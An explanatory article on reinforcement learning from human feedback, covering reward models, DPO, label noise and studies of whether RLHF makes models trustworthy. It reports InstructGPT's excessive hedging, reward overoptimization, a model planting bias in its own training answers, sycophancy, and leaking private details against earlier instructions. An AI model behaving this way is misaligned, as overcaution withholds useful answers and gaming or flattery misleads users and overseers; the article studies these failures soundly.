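# Human Feedback and Reward Models as the Basis of Trustworthy AI

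## How human comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when people can recognize a good result, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary, but nobody can write a formula for one. The judgments, called human feedback, can be comparisons, ratings, or thumbs up and down. A rater is anyone whose judgment is used in the training, whether a paid contractor, a subject expert, or an ordinary user who clicks a button under a chatbot's reply.

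People are too slow and too expensive to judge every output of a training run, so a reward model takes their place. It learns from a limited number of human judgments to score any answer by predicting how people would judge it, and the AI system then trains to raise its score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of this method, using simulated robots and Atari games. Raters compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and saw less than 1% of what the agent did. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022.

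### From a pretrained model to a set of comparisons

The process starts with a pretrained language model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Such a model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with more questions about capitals.

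Developers correct this by fine-tuning the model on prompts paired with good answers. People wrote most of those answers in the early recipes, but other models now write most of them. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here an action is a whole answer, so the policy is the AI system itself, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

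The policy then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better answer in a pair. The record of that choice is a preference label. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for the fine-tuning and 33,000 for the comparisons behind InstructGPT, the model that later systems followed.

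One reason to ask raters for comparisons rather than marks out of ten is that people have trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. However, a comparison label holds very little information. Some interfaces let raters show how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert describes how developers commonly reduce this to a simple choice between answers before training. The label also leaves out the rater's reasons and whether the chosen answer was any good, since the rater may have picked the less wrong of two wrong answers.

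### The Bradley-Terry model and the loss that fits it

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how a rater's choice depends on the quality of the two answers. Nearly everyone uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that each answer has a reward r, a number nobody can observe. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

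P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

If two answers have rewards of 3 and 1, the reward gap between them is 2. Since e^2 is about 7.39, the odds in favor of the better answer are 7.39 to 1, and raters choose it 7.39 / 8.39 = 88.1% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73.1% and a gap of 4 gives 98.2%. The curve flattens toward the top, so doubling the gap from 2 to 4 adds only about ten percentage points.

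In this model, a rater sometimes picks the worse answer, though rarely when the gap is wide. But people also make mistakes on easy comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. With that assumption, the chance of picking the better answer at a gap of 2 falls from 88.1% to 84.3%, and it never exceeds 95%, however wide the gap.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the labels:

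loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model scores one of the two invented answers 2 points above the other and the label agrees, the loss is 0.127. If the label disagrees, the loss is 2.127. A label that agrees widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.119, and one that disagrees narrows it with a gradient of size 0.881. If 88.1% of the labels on such pairs agree and 11.9% disagree, these effects cancel and the gap settles at 2. The fitted reward therefore summarizes how often raters chose one kind of answer over another, whether or not they were right.

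Most pairs get only one or a few labels, so the model has to combine evidence from similar pairs. If raters always preferred the same response in a pair, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grew without limit. Developers usually train on each label only once, which helps keep the model from overfitting a small sample.

### Why only differences count

Adding 100 to the reward of every answer leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, because the 100 cancels in the subtraction, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the labels would fit equally well if we added 100 to the reward of every answer to a cooking question and subtracted 50 from the reward of every answer to a legal question. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that two reward functions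 that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same ideal policy.

Because a reward model is fitted to comparisons, a high score means only that an answer should beat others to the same prompt, not that it is good, true or safe. The labels also contain no information about the value of features that never differ between the compared answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, shows this by treating the fit as a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features. For example, if both answers in every pair cite their sources, the reward model's score for an answer that doesn't is a guess.

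### Training the policy against the reward

In the last stage the policy answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human takes part in this loop. The algorithm does not chase the score alone, however. It maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀),

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the first has moved from the second: the average, over the answers that π gives, of log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)). It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The number β is the optimization pressure, or how hard training pushes the policy toward high reward and away from its starting point.

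Ziegler and colleagues justify the penalty by saying that it keeps the policy's answers varied, coherent, and close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

This objective has an exact solution. Multiply it by β, which does not change which policy is best, and fold the reward into the logarithm. What remains is a constant minus the divergence between π and one particular policy. A divergence cannot fall below zero, so the best choice is to match that policy:

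π*(answer) = π₀(answer) × e^(β × reward) / Z.

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(β × reward), then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. There are far too many answers to compute this sum, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning.

Z cancels when we compare any two answers, so the ideal solution multiplies the odds between them by e^(β × reward gap). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two answers have a reward gap of 2 and the policy starts out giving the better one only 10% of the time. The table shows how often the policy gives that answer under the ideal solution.

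| Optimization pressure β | Odds multiplied by | Chance of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.6 | 85.8% |
| 3 | 403 | 97.8% |

The starting policy matters a good deal at low pressure and much less at high pressure, where the reward dominates. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling β, so a value of β means little without knowing the spread of the rewards it multiplies.

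Many papers use β for the inverse of the quantity it represents here. Lambert, like Rafailov and colleagues, uses β for the weight on the penalty, so the solution contains e^(reward/β) and a larger β means that training changes the model less. A β of 0.1 in their notation is a β of 10 in the notation above. Liu and colleagues call the penalty weight τ, and in one part of their survey they use β for how closely a given rater's choices follow the reward.

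A reward model can also steer answers without further training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy produces N answers to a prompt and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N works much like a larger β, since the answer is selected from more candidates.

### Direct preference optimization

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a good reward model is hard to fit and that a poor one can badly damage the policy. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. If a policy is optimal for some reward, the reward gap between two answers can be calculated from the policy itself. The gap is 1/β times the difference in how much each answer's log-probability has risen since training began. Putting this gap into the Bradley-Terry loss lets training adjust the policy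 directly on the preference labels.

DPO uses the same labels as RLHF and makes the same assumption about how raters choose, but it trains the policy without a separate reward model. Errors in the labels therefore reach the policy directly, and developers have no reward model to test first on held-out comparisons. As in reward model training, a reversed label can have much more effect than a correct one. When a policy already ranks two answers correctly with an implied reward gap of 2, a correct label moves it with a weight of 0.119 and a reversed label with a weight of 0.881. Lambert reports that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several studies, but that developers still use it widely because it is much simpler to run.

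### Where corruption can enter

Corrupted feedback is feedback that departs from the considered judgment it is meant to record, for whatever reason. It arises with the rater or in the label. But a faultless set of labels can still produce a bad policy, because errors also enter further along the pipeline. In order, the points of entry are these:

1. The rater. A rater may not know enough to judge the answer, may be in a hurry, may share a misleading taste with most other raters, or may want to do harm.
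2. The label. A sound judgment can turn into a poor record through a wrong click, or through a form that demands a winner when the two answers are equally good.
3. The fitted reward. The reward model has to extrapolate to answers unlike any that raters compared, and it may give credit to a feature that merely happened to accompany the better answers.
4. The mix of rewards. Developers often train on several signals at once. The last stage of the recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, combined automatic checks of correctness with reward models of human preference, as Lambert recounts. Comparisons do not settle how much one signal should count against another, so somebody has to pick the weights.
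5. The optimization. Because β sits in an exponent, a reward gap that is wrong by 0.5 distorts the odds between two answers by a factor of 1.6 when β is 1 and by a factor of 148 when β is 10 (invented figures once more). Overoptimization is training so far against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality falls.
6. The reuse of outputs. A trained policy often supplies the answers for the next round of comparisons. This can help a great deal: on one summarization task Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels on the policy's newest outputs, and raters preferred the result 71% of the time to a policy whose reward model had only seen outputs of the original model. It also means that a fault in one round's policy shapes the answers that raters get to choose between in the next.

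## The argument that trustworthy AI depends on human feedback

Raters' choices teach a system to give answers that people prefer, and developers have hoped that they would also make it more trustworthy. In January 2022 OpenAI made models trained with RLHF the default in its commercial service. Its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), presented fine-tuning with people in the loop as a powerful way to make language models safer and more reliable. If that is right, how much people should trust such a system depends on the quality of its feedback. The claim is hard to assess, partly because "trustworthy" can mean many things.

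### Trustworthy, trusted and preferred

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The table summarizes NIST's definition of each. The last column adds an assessment, not NIST's, of how much a rater could tell about each characteristic from two answers to the same prompt.

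| Characteristic | Meaning | What a rater could tell from two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, accurately and without failure over time | Some false statements, but not how often the system fails |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Openly dangerous advice |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected changes | Almost nothing |
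| Accountable and transparent | People can find out about the system and its outputs, and can seek redress for harm | Nothing |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its outputs mean | Whether an explanation is clear, but not whether it is true of the system |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their information | Some disclosures of personal details |
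| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its developers address harmful bias and discrimination | Openly prejudiced statements |

Human feedback can support only some of the qualities that trustworthy AI requires. A system may treat people unfairly by answering the same question differently for different users, even when each answer looks fine by itself. Raters compare answers to one prompt, so they never see that difference. Rating also can't provide accountability, which depends on what the developer records and discloses.

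NIST regards validity and reliability as necessary for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, and warns that improving one characteristic can weaken another. It also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". On that view, a system that improves on one characteristic and gets worse on another may be less trustworthy overall, even if its average score goes up.

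The list may change because NIST is revising the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which contains the chapter. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

People trust a system when they rely on it, and the system is trustworthy if they are right to. They may put a good deal of trust in a chatbot that invents court cases in confident prose, and very little in a carefully tested system that may deserve more.

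Being preferred is different again, since it means only that raters chose an answer over the alternative they saw. In the OpenAI project that first applied RLHF to text, raters liked summaries that copied whole sentences from the original, so the models learned to copy. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers had only asked raters to ensure accuracy, and a copied sentence is at least accurate. The raters had roughly followed their instructions, and the system matched their preferences, but the researchers had wanted something else.

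### The argument and its weak points

The case for human feedback has four premises:

1. Nobody can write down a formula for the qualities we want in an answer.
2. People recognize those qualities when they compare answers.
3. A reward model carries their judgments over to answers that nobody has rated.
4. Training against the reward model gives the system those qualities.

The conclusion is that the system deserves trust only as far as the feedback is good.

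If all four premises are true, good feedback is enough to produce the qualities. The word "only" in the conclusion adds the claim that good feedback is also necessary, which the premises do not support. That claim requires that nothing else in the making or use of the system supplies those qualities or takes them away. OpenAI did not believe that even in 2022. It wrote that safety also depends on how a model is deployed, and it kept content filters, reviews of customers' applications and monitoring for misuse.

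The first premise held up well for summaries. Researchers had usually scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with raters about which of two summaries was better in about 57% of pairs from models trained by imitation. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. ROUGE was weakest at telling good summaries from slightly better ones, which is what a developer needs once a system is already decent.

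But summary quality is an unusually vague goal. A program can check whether code passes its tests, a sum is right, or an answer contains a certain phone number. For some other qualities, developers can write down principles and have an AI model apply them. People still have to decide what to check, and NIST asks for human judgment there, in choosing metrics and thresholds, which is a different job from rating thousands of answers.

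People recognize some qualities better than others. While building InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters to mark outputs that were "potentially harmful", but stopped because raters had to speculate too much about how the text would be used. Toxic text is harmful in a chatbot but can be useful for training a toxicity filter, so raters cannot judge harm from the text alone. They also might misjudge what users wanted, since they had not written the prompts, and some answers are beyond their ability to check. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and concluded that it was still unclear how to collect feedback that is efficient, effective and unbiased, especially on subjective matters.

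The third premise can also fail because labels leave out the rater's reasons. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a case in which the model in training puts a bias into its own better answers. For example, the most helpful answers may also tend to recommend a particular brand. Raters choose them because they are helpful, but the labels fit a preference for the brand just as well, so the reward model may reward both helpfulness and the brand. RLHF then strengthens both, and the finished system may recommend the brand consistently. This can happen even if no rater likes the brand or makes a mistake. Reward models can also fail outright on answers unlike any in their training data.

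The fourth premise holds only if optimization against the reward model is limited. Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies more and more strongly against an early reward model, and found that summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences. Too much training can therefore make the fourth premise fail even if the first three are true.

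### The summarization study of 2020

Despite these problems, the argument persuaded many people, in large part because of two OpenAI projects. In one, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They kept 123,169 posts that included a summary by the poster and collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries. To prevent length from deciding the comparisons, they kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long.

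OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a project in which the researchers put much of their effort into the raters. In an earlier project, raters had often given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were average. This time OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. The researchers compared many summaries themselves before writing the instructions. They trained the raters on a shared set of examples, answered questions in a chat room, discussed disagreements on video calls, and dismissed those who did worst. Before reading each post, raters wrote down what its summaries seemed to mean, which revealed ambiguities that were easy to miss after reading the post. Raters spent thousands of hours on the training set.

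On one subset of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Across the training data, two raters agreed 72% of the time.

In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, single raters agreed with researchers 72% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer, all were equally hard, and raters and researchers were equally accurate and erred independently, each person would be right about 83% of the time, since 0.83² + 0.17² is about 0.72. The majority of three raters would then be right 92% of the time and agree with a researcher 78% of the time. Where the study had enough labels to take a majority, it agreed with researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for single raters. Much of the disagreement therefore behaved like random error, which averaging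 reduces. The calculation can't reveal mistakes that raters and researchers shared.

The reward model did well on several tests of the third premise:

- Raters made small edits that improved a summary. The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, against 84.1% for a separate group of people.
- The researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it said the wrong person had done something. The model chose the original 97.2% of the time.
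- On news articles, which none of its labels covered, the model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time. Raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

However, the reward model favored longer summaries. When an improving edit made the summary shorter, it scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred that version 76.4% of the time. More data would have helped only slowly, since each doubling of the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points to the reward model's accuracy.

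The policies trained against the reward model were clearly better than those trained by imitation alone. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times the size. On a seven-point scale, 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries received the top score, compared with 20% for the imitation model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. The feedback model improved most on coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes), but also on accuracy and coherence.

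Some of this came from the raters' preference for longer summaries. The models learned to write up to the length limit. When the researchers controlled for length, the larger model beat the human summaries in 65% of comparisons, down from 70%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation model.

This was close to an ideal case for human feedback because the texts were short, raters could see the original, and the researchers had spent a long time deciding what a good summary was. OpenAI cautioned that the method can train a model toward a behavior somebody has already defined, but does not determine what that behavior should be.

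### InstructGPT

Two years later Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to nearly everything OpenAI's customers asked for, from brainstorming to questions about code. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers and did the ranking. They had passed a screening test that measured how well they handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. More than 96% of the data was in English. For each prompt a rater ranked four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts for the reward model could yield at least about 200,000 comparisons. But those pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Most comparisons had only one rater, to save money.

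Raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The researchers split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested each model on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of new raters 69.6% of the time. This small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. But all the raters were hired through the same two services, worked in the same setting and had the same instructions.

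Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Part of that gain came from the initial fine-tuning on good answers. But InstructGPT still won 73% of comparisons against a large model that had only been fine-tuned this way, so training on rankings had added a good deal.

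Its effects on the characteristics in NIST's list were much less even:

- On tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3.
- On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the smallest model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.
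- It produced about 25% less toxic text when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when told to be toxic it was much more so.
- On two tests of social bias it showed no improvement, and the request for respect actually made its measured bias worse.

The toxicity results suggest that the model had learned to follow instructions, which is what most of its training rewarded. It became more respectful or nastier depending on which the user asked for. The model trained only by imitation was the least toxic, but raters also liked it least in the toxicity test, possibly because its answers were very short or broken.

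Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected the training labels. In the final evaluation, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they really cared about. They knew that the training feedback measured something slightly different from their actual goal. They left the hard cases, where a user asks for something harmful, to later work.

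InstructGPT's excessive hedging closely fits the argument's conclusion. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected their own instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows. The raters had apparently rewarded hedging, and the reward model learned to do the same. The instruction was reasonable, and nobody had been careless or dishonest.

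Ouyang and colleagues say the system learned the judgment of its raters, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and also their own, since they wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases. OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts, and the first names on the waiting list for access had come from OpenAI's own employees. The researchers wanted to show that the method could align a system with a specific group for a specific purpose, which is a more modest claim than that the method makes a system trustworthy. They did not present any of these groups as the right source of preferences.

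### More RLHF, more trust?

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested the larger claim directly on four open models: Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For feedback, they used about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset of conversations, in which raters had judged answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Each model first learned to imitate the chosen answers. The researchers then trained two versions of it, one with reinforcement learning against a reward model and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO). The reward model ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly, which made it about as accurate as InstructGPT's. The researchers tested every model before training, after imitation and at the end, so they could see which stage caused each change.

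| Quality | Test | Average change | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing wrongdoing | 983 descriptions of immoral acts; the model says whether each is wrong | Improved by 31% | Imitation, then further gains from the comparisons |
| Stereotypes | 1,152 statements about 24 demographic groups; the model says whether it agrees | Agreement rose by 150% | Imitation |
| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA | Accuracy fell by 25% | Imitation |
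| Privacy | 1,800 requests for details the model has just been told are private | Leakage rose by 12% | The comparisons |
| Toxicity | About 1,200 sentence openings likely to draw out toxic text | Almost none | Imitation raised it slightly; the comparisons lowered it |

The percentages are relative to the models' rates before training. The 31% means that the models failed to condemn 56.8% of the immoral acts before training and 38.3% or 40.3% afterward, depending on the method. Agreement with stereotypes rose from under 40% of statements to over 80%.

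The full RLHF process made the models more biased, but the last column shows that most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes came from the imitation stage, as did most of the loss of truthfulness. That stage uses no reward model and no comparisons, so they were not the main cause of either change.

The chosen answers were doubtful examples to imitate, because a language model had written them and a rater had only judged each one better than one alternative. Li and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector over the training data, and it scored 5.7% of the chosen answers as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the chosen answers made the models slightly more toxic, because some of those answers were themselves toxic. Training on the comparisons then made the models less toxic, because the raters had mostly picked the less toxic answer.

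For privacy, by contrast, most of the damage came from the comparisons. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned from helpfulness labels to comply with the latest request, even when an earlier instruction forbade it. The test is somewhat artificial, because the user who asks for the phone number has just supplied it. But a tendency to ignore earlier instructions could also do damage in other situations.

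The two largest effects also call for caution, because a model that had merely become more likely to say "yes" would show both. It would do worse on the stereotype test, where "yes" always means agreeing with a stereotype, and better on the wrongdoing test, where "yes" is always correct because the researchers used only immoral acts. Li and colleagues attribute the stereotype result to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and the same tendency might account for some of the apparent moral progress. Testing harmless acts as well, for which the right answer is "no", would have separated the two explanations.

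Even if the moral gain is real, it does not closely match any of NIST's seven characteristics, because recognizing that an act is wrong is different from being safe or fair. The models got worse on truthfulness, privacy and fairness, which are all close to items on the list. NIST judges a system's trustworthiness by its weakest characteristic, and by that standard the trained models were less trustworthy than the ones they started from.

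InstructGPT had improved on TruthfulQA, but these models declined. The two studies differ in many ways, and they used slightly different tests. OpenAI had people judge free-form answers, while Li and colleagues used multiple choice. One likely reason for the different results is that OpenAI's imitation stage used answers that screened contractors had written for the purpose. Size may also matter, since the one InstructGPT model that became less truthful had 1.3 billion parameters, and the models here had between 1.4 and 7 billion.

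Li and colleagues also tried to trace the changes to particular training examples. Their method estimates how a model's loss on a test would change if one example were given slightly more weight in training, which avoids retraining the model for each example. The estimates mostly matched human intuition on examples the researchers picked by hand, which is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. For truthfulness in the largest Pythia model, a small number of examples seemed to cause most of the change during imitation. If so, a developer could repair a good deal by deleting a few bad examples and keeping the rest of the feedback.

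The experiment refutes the idea that training on human preferences makes a system trustworthy by default. It is much weaker evidence about whether better feedback would do so, because the researchers never varied the quality of the feedback. They used one dataset, whose raters had not been looking for stereotypes, misconceptions or leaked phone numbers, and the models mostly failed to improve on those things. Someone who accepts the four premises could reply that they would expect this result, since the feedback was poor for these purposes. That reply is fair, but it makes "good feedback" mean feedback that covers every quality we care about, and no general-purpose dataset is likely to do that.

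### Whether the result holds for newer models

Li and colleagues expected larger models to show the same trends, because earlier research had not found larger models to be more trustworthy in the areas that got worse. That is an extrapolation, and the models they tested are now old and very small. *Aligning to What?* (2025) partly tests this expectation on Llama 3 and Mistral models. It covers covert bias, which appears in how a model treats a dialect such as African American English rather than in what it says openly about a group. The models already had these biases after pretraining, and RLHF did not meaningfully change them, whatever the training method, dataset or starting model. One dataset was entirely in African American English, to test whether a shortage of such text in pretraining was the cause.

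This result is closer to InstructGPT's, where bias stayed about the same, than to the steep rise that Li and colleagues measured. The two findings can both be right. Asking a model whether it agrees with a stereotype mostly tests how it responds to the question, which preference training easily changes. The associations a model learned from billions of sentences in pretraining may be much harder to change with tens of thousands of comparisons.

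The general finding, that RLHF doesn't reliably remove bias, has held up on somewhat newer models. But the 150% and 25% figures can't be assumed to hold for the systems people use in late 2026, because those two changes came mainly from imitation, and developers have since altered that stage a great deal. Newer models now write most of the answers to be imitated. To find out whether the effect persists, researchers would have to test a current model before imitation, after it, and again after reinforcement learning, using questions whose right answer is "no" as often as "yes".

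## Mistaken labels and honest disagreement

Li and colleagues trained their models on Anthropic's public dataset of conversations, which contains some odd labels. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, one answer suggested a large bed, a pillow and toys, but the rater chose the other, which told the user to talk to the dog and let it explain what it needs. Another user wanted more things to do in San Diego, and the rater preferred an answer recommending Legoland and the zoo over one recommending shopping and craft beer.

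The dog label is probably a mistake, meaning that the rater would take it back on a second look. The San Diego label reflects a taste. Another rater could disagree, choose the shopping and the beer, and stand by that choice, and neither would be wrong.

Mistakes and honest disagreements look the same in the data, because in both cases some other rater would have chosen the opposite label. Reversing the label makes the data more accurate if the rater made a mistake, but deletes the rater's opinion if the label was intended.

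### What agreement statistics can show

Developers usually check labels by measuring how often two people agree. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give a figure of about 63% for Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, against the 72.6% that OpenAI found among InstructGPT's raters. Two people who chose at random would agree half the time, so these figures look better than they are. A statistic called Fleiss's kappa corrects for this:

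kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement is 50%, then 63% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26 and 72.6% gives 0.45. By convention, a kappa above 0.2 is fair and one above 0.4 is moderate.

Neither statistic shows why people differ. The raters of Reddit summaries agreed 72% of the time, which is what we would expect if each rater were right 83% of the time. We would expect the same agreement if raters never made mistakes but 56% of the comparisons were matters of taste that split them evenly. More training would help only in the first case.

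High agreement does not prove that labels are right. Raters who all believe the same myth will agree and be wrong, and a bias that many raters share raises both agreement and error. A better test is to let raters hear each other's reasons and then ask them again. The researchers in the summarization study agreed far more often on comparisons they had discussed, so most of their differences were probably not fundamental. This test is not conclusive, though, because people also defer to confident colleagues.

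### An audit of Anthropic's labels

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, audited Anthropic's dataset in two steps. They first scored both answers in every comparison with eight public reward models from near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, and counted how many agreed with the human label.

| Models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | All comparisons |
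|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The models contradicted the label unanimously in 7.1% of cases and by majority in another 18.7%.

Three people then relabeled 160 comparisons, 40 from each row of the table. They could pick either answer, or say that both were good or both were bad, and they had to explain their choices. They generally agreed with the original label more often when more of the models had agreed with it.

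Finally, the researchers read through the problem cases and sorted them by cause. They looked at labels that all eight models and most of the relabelers opposed, at pairs in which most relabelers found both answers bad, and at pairs on which the relabelers disagreed with each other. They found six sources of unreliability:

| Source | Share of labels opposed by all models and most relabelers | Share of pairs with two bad answers | Share of pairs that divided the relabelers |
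|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mistakes | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Questions of taste, such as what to see in San Diego | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria: one person wants a direct answer, another a follow-up question | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds: people see the same flaw, but not as equally serious | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

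Most labels that contradict every model's prediction are mistakes, while differences between people's labels usually reflect honest disagreement. Pairs of bad answers are a separate problem. If both answers explain how to cheat on an exam, the rater has no good choice, but the original form still required raters to pick one.

The relabelers had a higher kappa on harmlessness than on helpfulness, even though the models contradicted far more of the harmlessness labels. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the bad pairs explain this too, because people were often agreeing that both answers were bad, which the original form could not record. Many of the harmlessness labels meant very little, despite the higher agreement.

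The 64% figure comes from a small sample. The published percentages are consistent with 21 mistakes among 33 labels, out of the 40 that the researchers sampled from that group. If the sample is typical, clear mistakes in this group make up about 4% of the dataset, much less than the quarter of all labels that most of the models contradicted. The number of clear mistakes in the other groups is unknown.

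"Mistake" is also the auditors' judgment, since nobody asked the original raters whether they would change their choices. In one published example, a user wants to organize a funeral service for a friend's relative. The rater chose an answer that said to contact a funeral service provider over one that said to ask the friend first. Yeh and colleagues count this as a mistake because asking first is more respectful. But the rater might well defend the choice, because the user had asked how to organize a service.

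### Cleaning, and the trouble with the yardstick

Yeh and colleagues used their findings to clean the dataset automatically. They flipped the labels that all eight models contradicted and removed the harmlessness comparisons where only one to three models agreed with the label (the group with the most pairs of bad answers). They kept everything else to preserve honest disagreement. They then trained Llama 3 8B by DPO on the cleaned and the original data. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts, and the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time.

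However, the labels were checked using eight learned reward models, and when a model and a rater differ, the model may be wrong. Five of the eight had trained on the dataset they were auditing. That probably made them flag too few labels, since a model trained on a label should tend to reproduce it, so the labels they did flag are somewhat more likely to be wrong. But six of the eight had also trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's scores. Eight votes from such similar models are much weaker evidence than eight independent votes, and another version of GPT-4 judged the final contest. The cleaning may have partly replaced the raters' taste with GPT-4's.

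One result supports this. A separate reward model scored the answers of the model trained on cleaned data at 7.32 on average, against 5.30 without cleaning. A cruder rule, which flipped every label that most of the eight models contradicted, led to a score of 7.40. That rule must have overturned many honest disagreements, but doing so did no harm by this measure.

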